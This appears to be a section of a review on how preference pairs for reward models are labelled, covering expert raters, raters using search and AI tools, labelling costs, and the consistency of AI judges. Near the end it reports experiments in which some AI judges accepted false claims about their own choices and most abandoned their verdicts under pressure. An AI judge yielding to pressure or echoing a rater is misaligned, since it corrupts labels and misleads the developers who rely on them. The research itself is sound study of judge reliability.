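Some subjects need raters who have studied them. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) built *Multimodal RewardBench*, a test for reward models that judge answers to questions about images. They hired experts through Surge AI at $250 an hour for mathematics and each of 30 college subjects. Three people judged each pair of answers.

If one judgment takes five minutes, an expert costs about $21 per pair and a panel of three costs $62.50. A budget of $50,000 buys 200 hours of expert time, enough for a panel to judge 800 pairs. At that price, experts are more practical for a test set than for a training set of a hundred thousand pairs or more. Even for this test set, the researchers used experts for fewer than half of the 5,211 pairs and took the rest from datasets that already had correct answers.

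The experts did find problems that an automatic check of final answers would have missed. For the knowledge and mathematics questions, the researchers first chose responses that reached the right final answer. The experts then read the reasoning, and their objections removed 40% of the examples. The study did not ask crowdworkers to read the same reasoning, so it doesn't show how many of the flaws only an expert could have found.

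Asking about correctness before preference also lets a developer tell which of the two a label reflects. For general requests, raters first said whether each response was correct, then which was better. If only one response was correct, the pair tested accuracy. If both were correct or both were wrong, it tested preference.

It remains unclear how much expert labels would improve a reward model. Jha compared expert and crowd labels in MultiPref but did not train reward models on them. Both groups judged the same pairs, so someone could train one reward model on each set of labels and test both on pairs with planted errors.

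### Raters with search engines and AI models

Raters can sometimes look up facts they don't know. The largest published trial of this method is in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which used fewer than 20 trained raters, including some of the researchers. The raters had to check facts with a search engine, and they had an AI model run code to see whether it worked. They could consult other models but had to make the final judgment themselves.

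The researchers compared four labelling methods by using each to relabel some of their trusted pairs. The table gives the share of new labels that matched the trusted ones.

| Who judged | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People alone | 81% | 76% |
| People and models together | 87% | 77% |
| People and models, with similar trusted pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

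Working with models raised people's accuracy by six points on objective pairs but only one point on subjective pairs. This would make sense if the tools mainly supply facts, since a rater can use a search engine to check a date but not to find out how much detail a stranger wanted.

The figures exaggerate the advantage, though, because people with tools made the trusted labels. Any method similar to theirs will tend to produce the same labels, including the mistakes. The method in the last row has a further advantage, since its models see examples from the trusted set that show how its creators decide similar cases.

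A separate experiment avoids some of this circularity by testing the reward models trained on the labels. Liu and colleagues had the same raters label three similar sets of pairs under different conditions, then trained a reward model on each set. Without the new labels, the model averaged 71.0 on a set of public tests. The average rose to 71.4 with labels from raters who saw only the conversation and the two responses, to 72.1 when raters also had notes on each pair, including criteria for judging it, and to 74.2 with the full procedure, including the tools.

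The three sets differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the gain of 0.4 from unaided raters could be luck. The gain of 3.2 from the full procedure is too large to be luck. The notes added 0.7 points and the full procedure another 2.1, which suggests that access to information helped more than instructions. Several of the tests check whether a reward model can recognise correct answers, so they favor labels from raters who verified facts.

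Liu and colleagues estimate that each label cost between 10 and 70 cents. The true cost was higher, because researchers helped with the labelling unpaid. Even at 70 cents a label, $50,000 would pay for about 71,000 labels, or for 800 pairs labelled by panels of three experts at $250 an hour.

These labels are less suitable for learning about taste, because raters applied criteria that AI models had drafted for each pair instead of reporting their own preferences. Raters also gave priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may miss minority preferences. They used AI models with search for questions that only a specialist could judge, because they did not want to pay for experts.

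### Which pairs need a person?

Liu and colleagues' figures are a reason for caution about leaving many pairs to AI models alone, even when that is the cheapest way to have them judged. If three quarters of pairs are objective, people working alone would match about 80% of the trusted labels. That figure would fall to 75% if models judged the objective pairs and people judged the rest, and rise to about 84% if people and models worked together on every pair.

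Sending pairs to specialists by subject looks easier. People who checked 500 of the AI-written notes agreed with the type of task 96% of the time and with whether the pair was objective 87% of the time. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 pairs concern medicine. Having one doctor judge each of these, at $250 an hour and five minutes a pair, would cost about $21,000, and ordinary labels for the rest, at 50 cents each, would add $4,500. Having doctors judge all 10,000 pairs would cost more than $200,000.

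A developer can also look for the subjects on which the current reward model fails. Liu and colleagues tested theirs on the trusted pairs and used the results to choose new pairs for labelling. If the model gave the correct response a probability $p$ of being better, they looked for $k$ similar pairs, where

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5,\\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5. \end{cases}$$

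Each mistake led to eight new pairs, and each correct prediction made with 90% confidence led to one. AI models labelled the new pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. The method can find shared errors only if someone has already labelled a few of the affected pairs correctly.

### Can an AI judge replace the rater?

AI judges are cheaper than people and aren't affected by fatigue, but they don't always repeat their verdicts. Haldar and Hockenmaier had three openly released models judge the same MT-Bench conversations three times with identical instructions, choosing either side or a tie. The most consistent model, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict all three times in 61.3% of cases, so any two of its runs agreed in at most about 74% of cases on average. Human raters in earlier studies repeated their own judgments about as often, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

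Much of this inconsistency comes from a setting that makes a model choose its words partly at random. Turning it off makes the model repeat its verdicts but doesn't make them more accurate. When the three models checked summaries for factual errors, they were 0.2 to 0.7 points less accurate with the setting off than in a single ordinary run. A majority vote over three ordinary runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points but took three times as much computation.

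An AI judge that gives consistent verdicts under one instruction may still change them when the instruction is reworded. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested five models with almost no randomness in their output. For example, the models judged whether a response was "understandable" or, in a reworded version, "clear and easy to comprehend". The models' verdicts had a kappa of 0.89 when the instruction stayed the same, but only 0.24 or 0.40 across rewordings, depending on which of the paper's averages one uses. Ten freelancers who worked from the same rewordings had a kappa of 0.80.

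The researchers work for Upwork, which has a commercial interest in human raters, and the tasks were scores and yes-or-no questions, not comparisons. Still, the judges' answers were steady until the wording changed, which resembles a constructed preference. The judges were steadiest, at 0.69, when deciding whether an answer followed from the evidence supplied, but reached only 0.26 when judging the general quality of a conversation. Combining verdicts from several wordings helped, and doing so selectively gave most of the benefit for about twice the cost of a single verdict.

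A judge can give consistent scores and still be inaccurate. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small models score 300 responses from 0 to 100, three times each. One gave identical scores on 97.3% of the responses and the other on 92.3%. But their scores correlated only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average scores from nine people, and the first judge's scores were 23 points too high on average. The people agreed with each other almost perfectly, at 0.967, perhaps because a very weak model had written the responses and many were obviously bad, which would mean the judges failed on easy cases.

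This limits another plausible way of choosing pairs for human review, picking those where an AI judge contradicts itself. With Qwen 3 on MT-Bench, people would review the 38.7% of cases without a unanimous verdict. With Tiwari's first judge, they would review fewer than 3% of responses and miss most of the judge's errors.

All of these judges are much less capable than the strongest models now available. Subasic and colleagues included the newer GPT-5.1, but they measured how often it agreed with GPT-4o, not with itself. The two models' agreement was high on objective tasks (0.82) and low on summaries (0.25). Newer judges may be more consistent and more accurate, but a developer would have to repeat the tests of both on them to know.

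### Judges that give way

AI judges also sometimes accept a false statement about which response they chose. After fifteen models had chosen between two responses from HH-RLHF and given their reasons, Wu congratulated them on choosing the other one and asked them to explain. Nine models almost always objected, accepting the false statement in at most 1.5% of trials. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%.

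The models had an advantage over the people in Wu's choice-blindness experiment because they could reread their original answer in the conversation. When Wu had them first give only a choice, without reasons, four of the fifteen became significantly more likely to accept the false statement. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six others still objected almost every time.

Open pressure changed models' choices much more often than a false statement did. When Wu correctly stated a model's choice but pressed it to change that choice, the median model did so in 91.4% of trials. An ordinary labelling job ends after the first verdict, so this figure is not an error rate for AI labels. The result matters more when a rater and a model discuss a pair. If a rater says she prefers response B and asks whether the model agrees, the model may only repeat her opinion.

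AI assistance can also influence the raters' judgments. To save time, Liu and colleagues had AI models mark responses to objective questions as correct or incorrect before the raters read them. A hurried rater could accept a mark without checking it, and the label would then reflect the model's judgment instead of the rater's. A developer could measure this by planting some wrong marks and counting how many the raters overrule.
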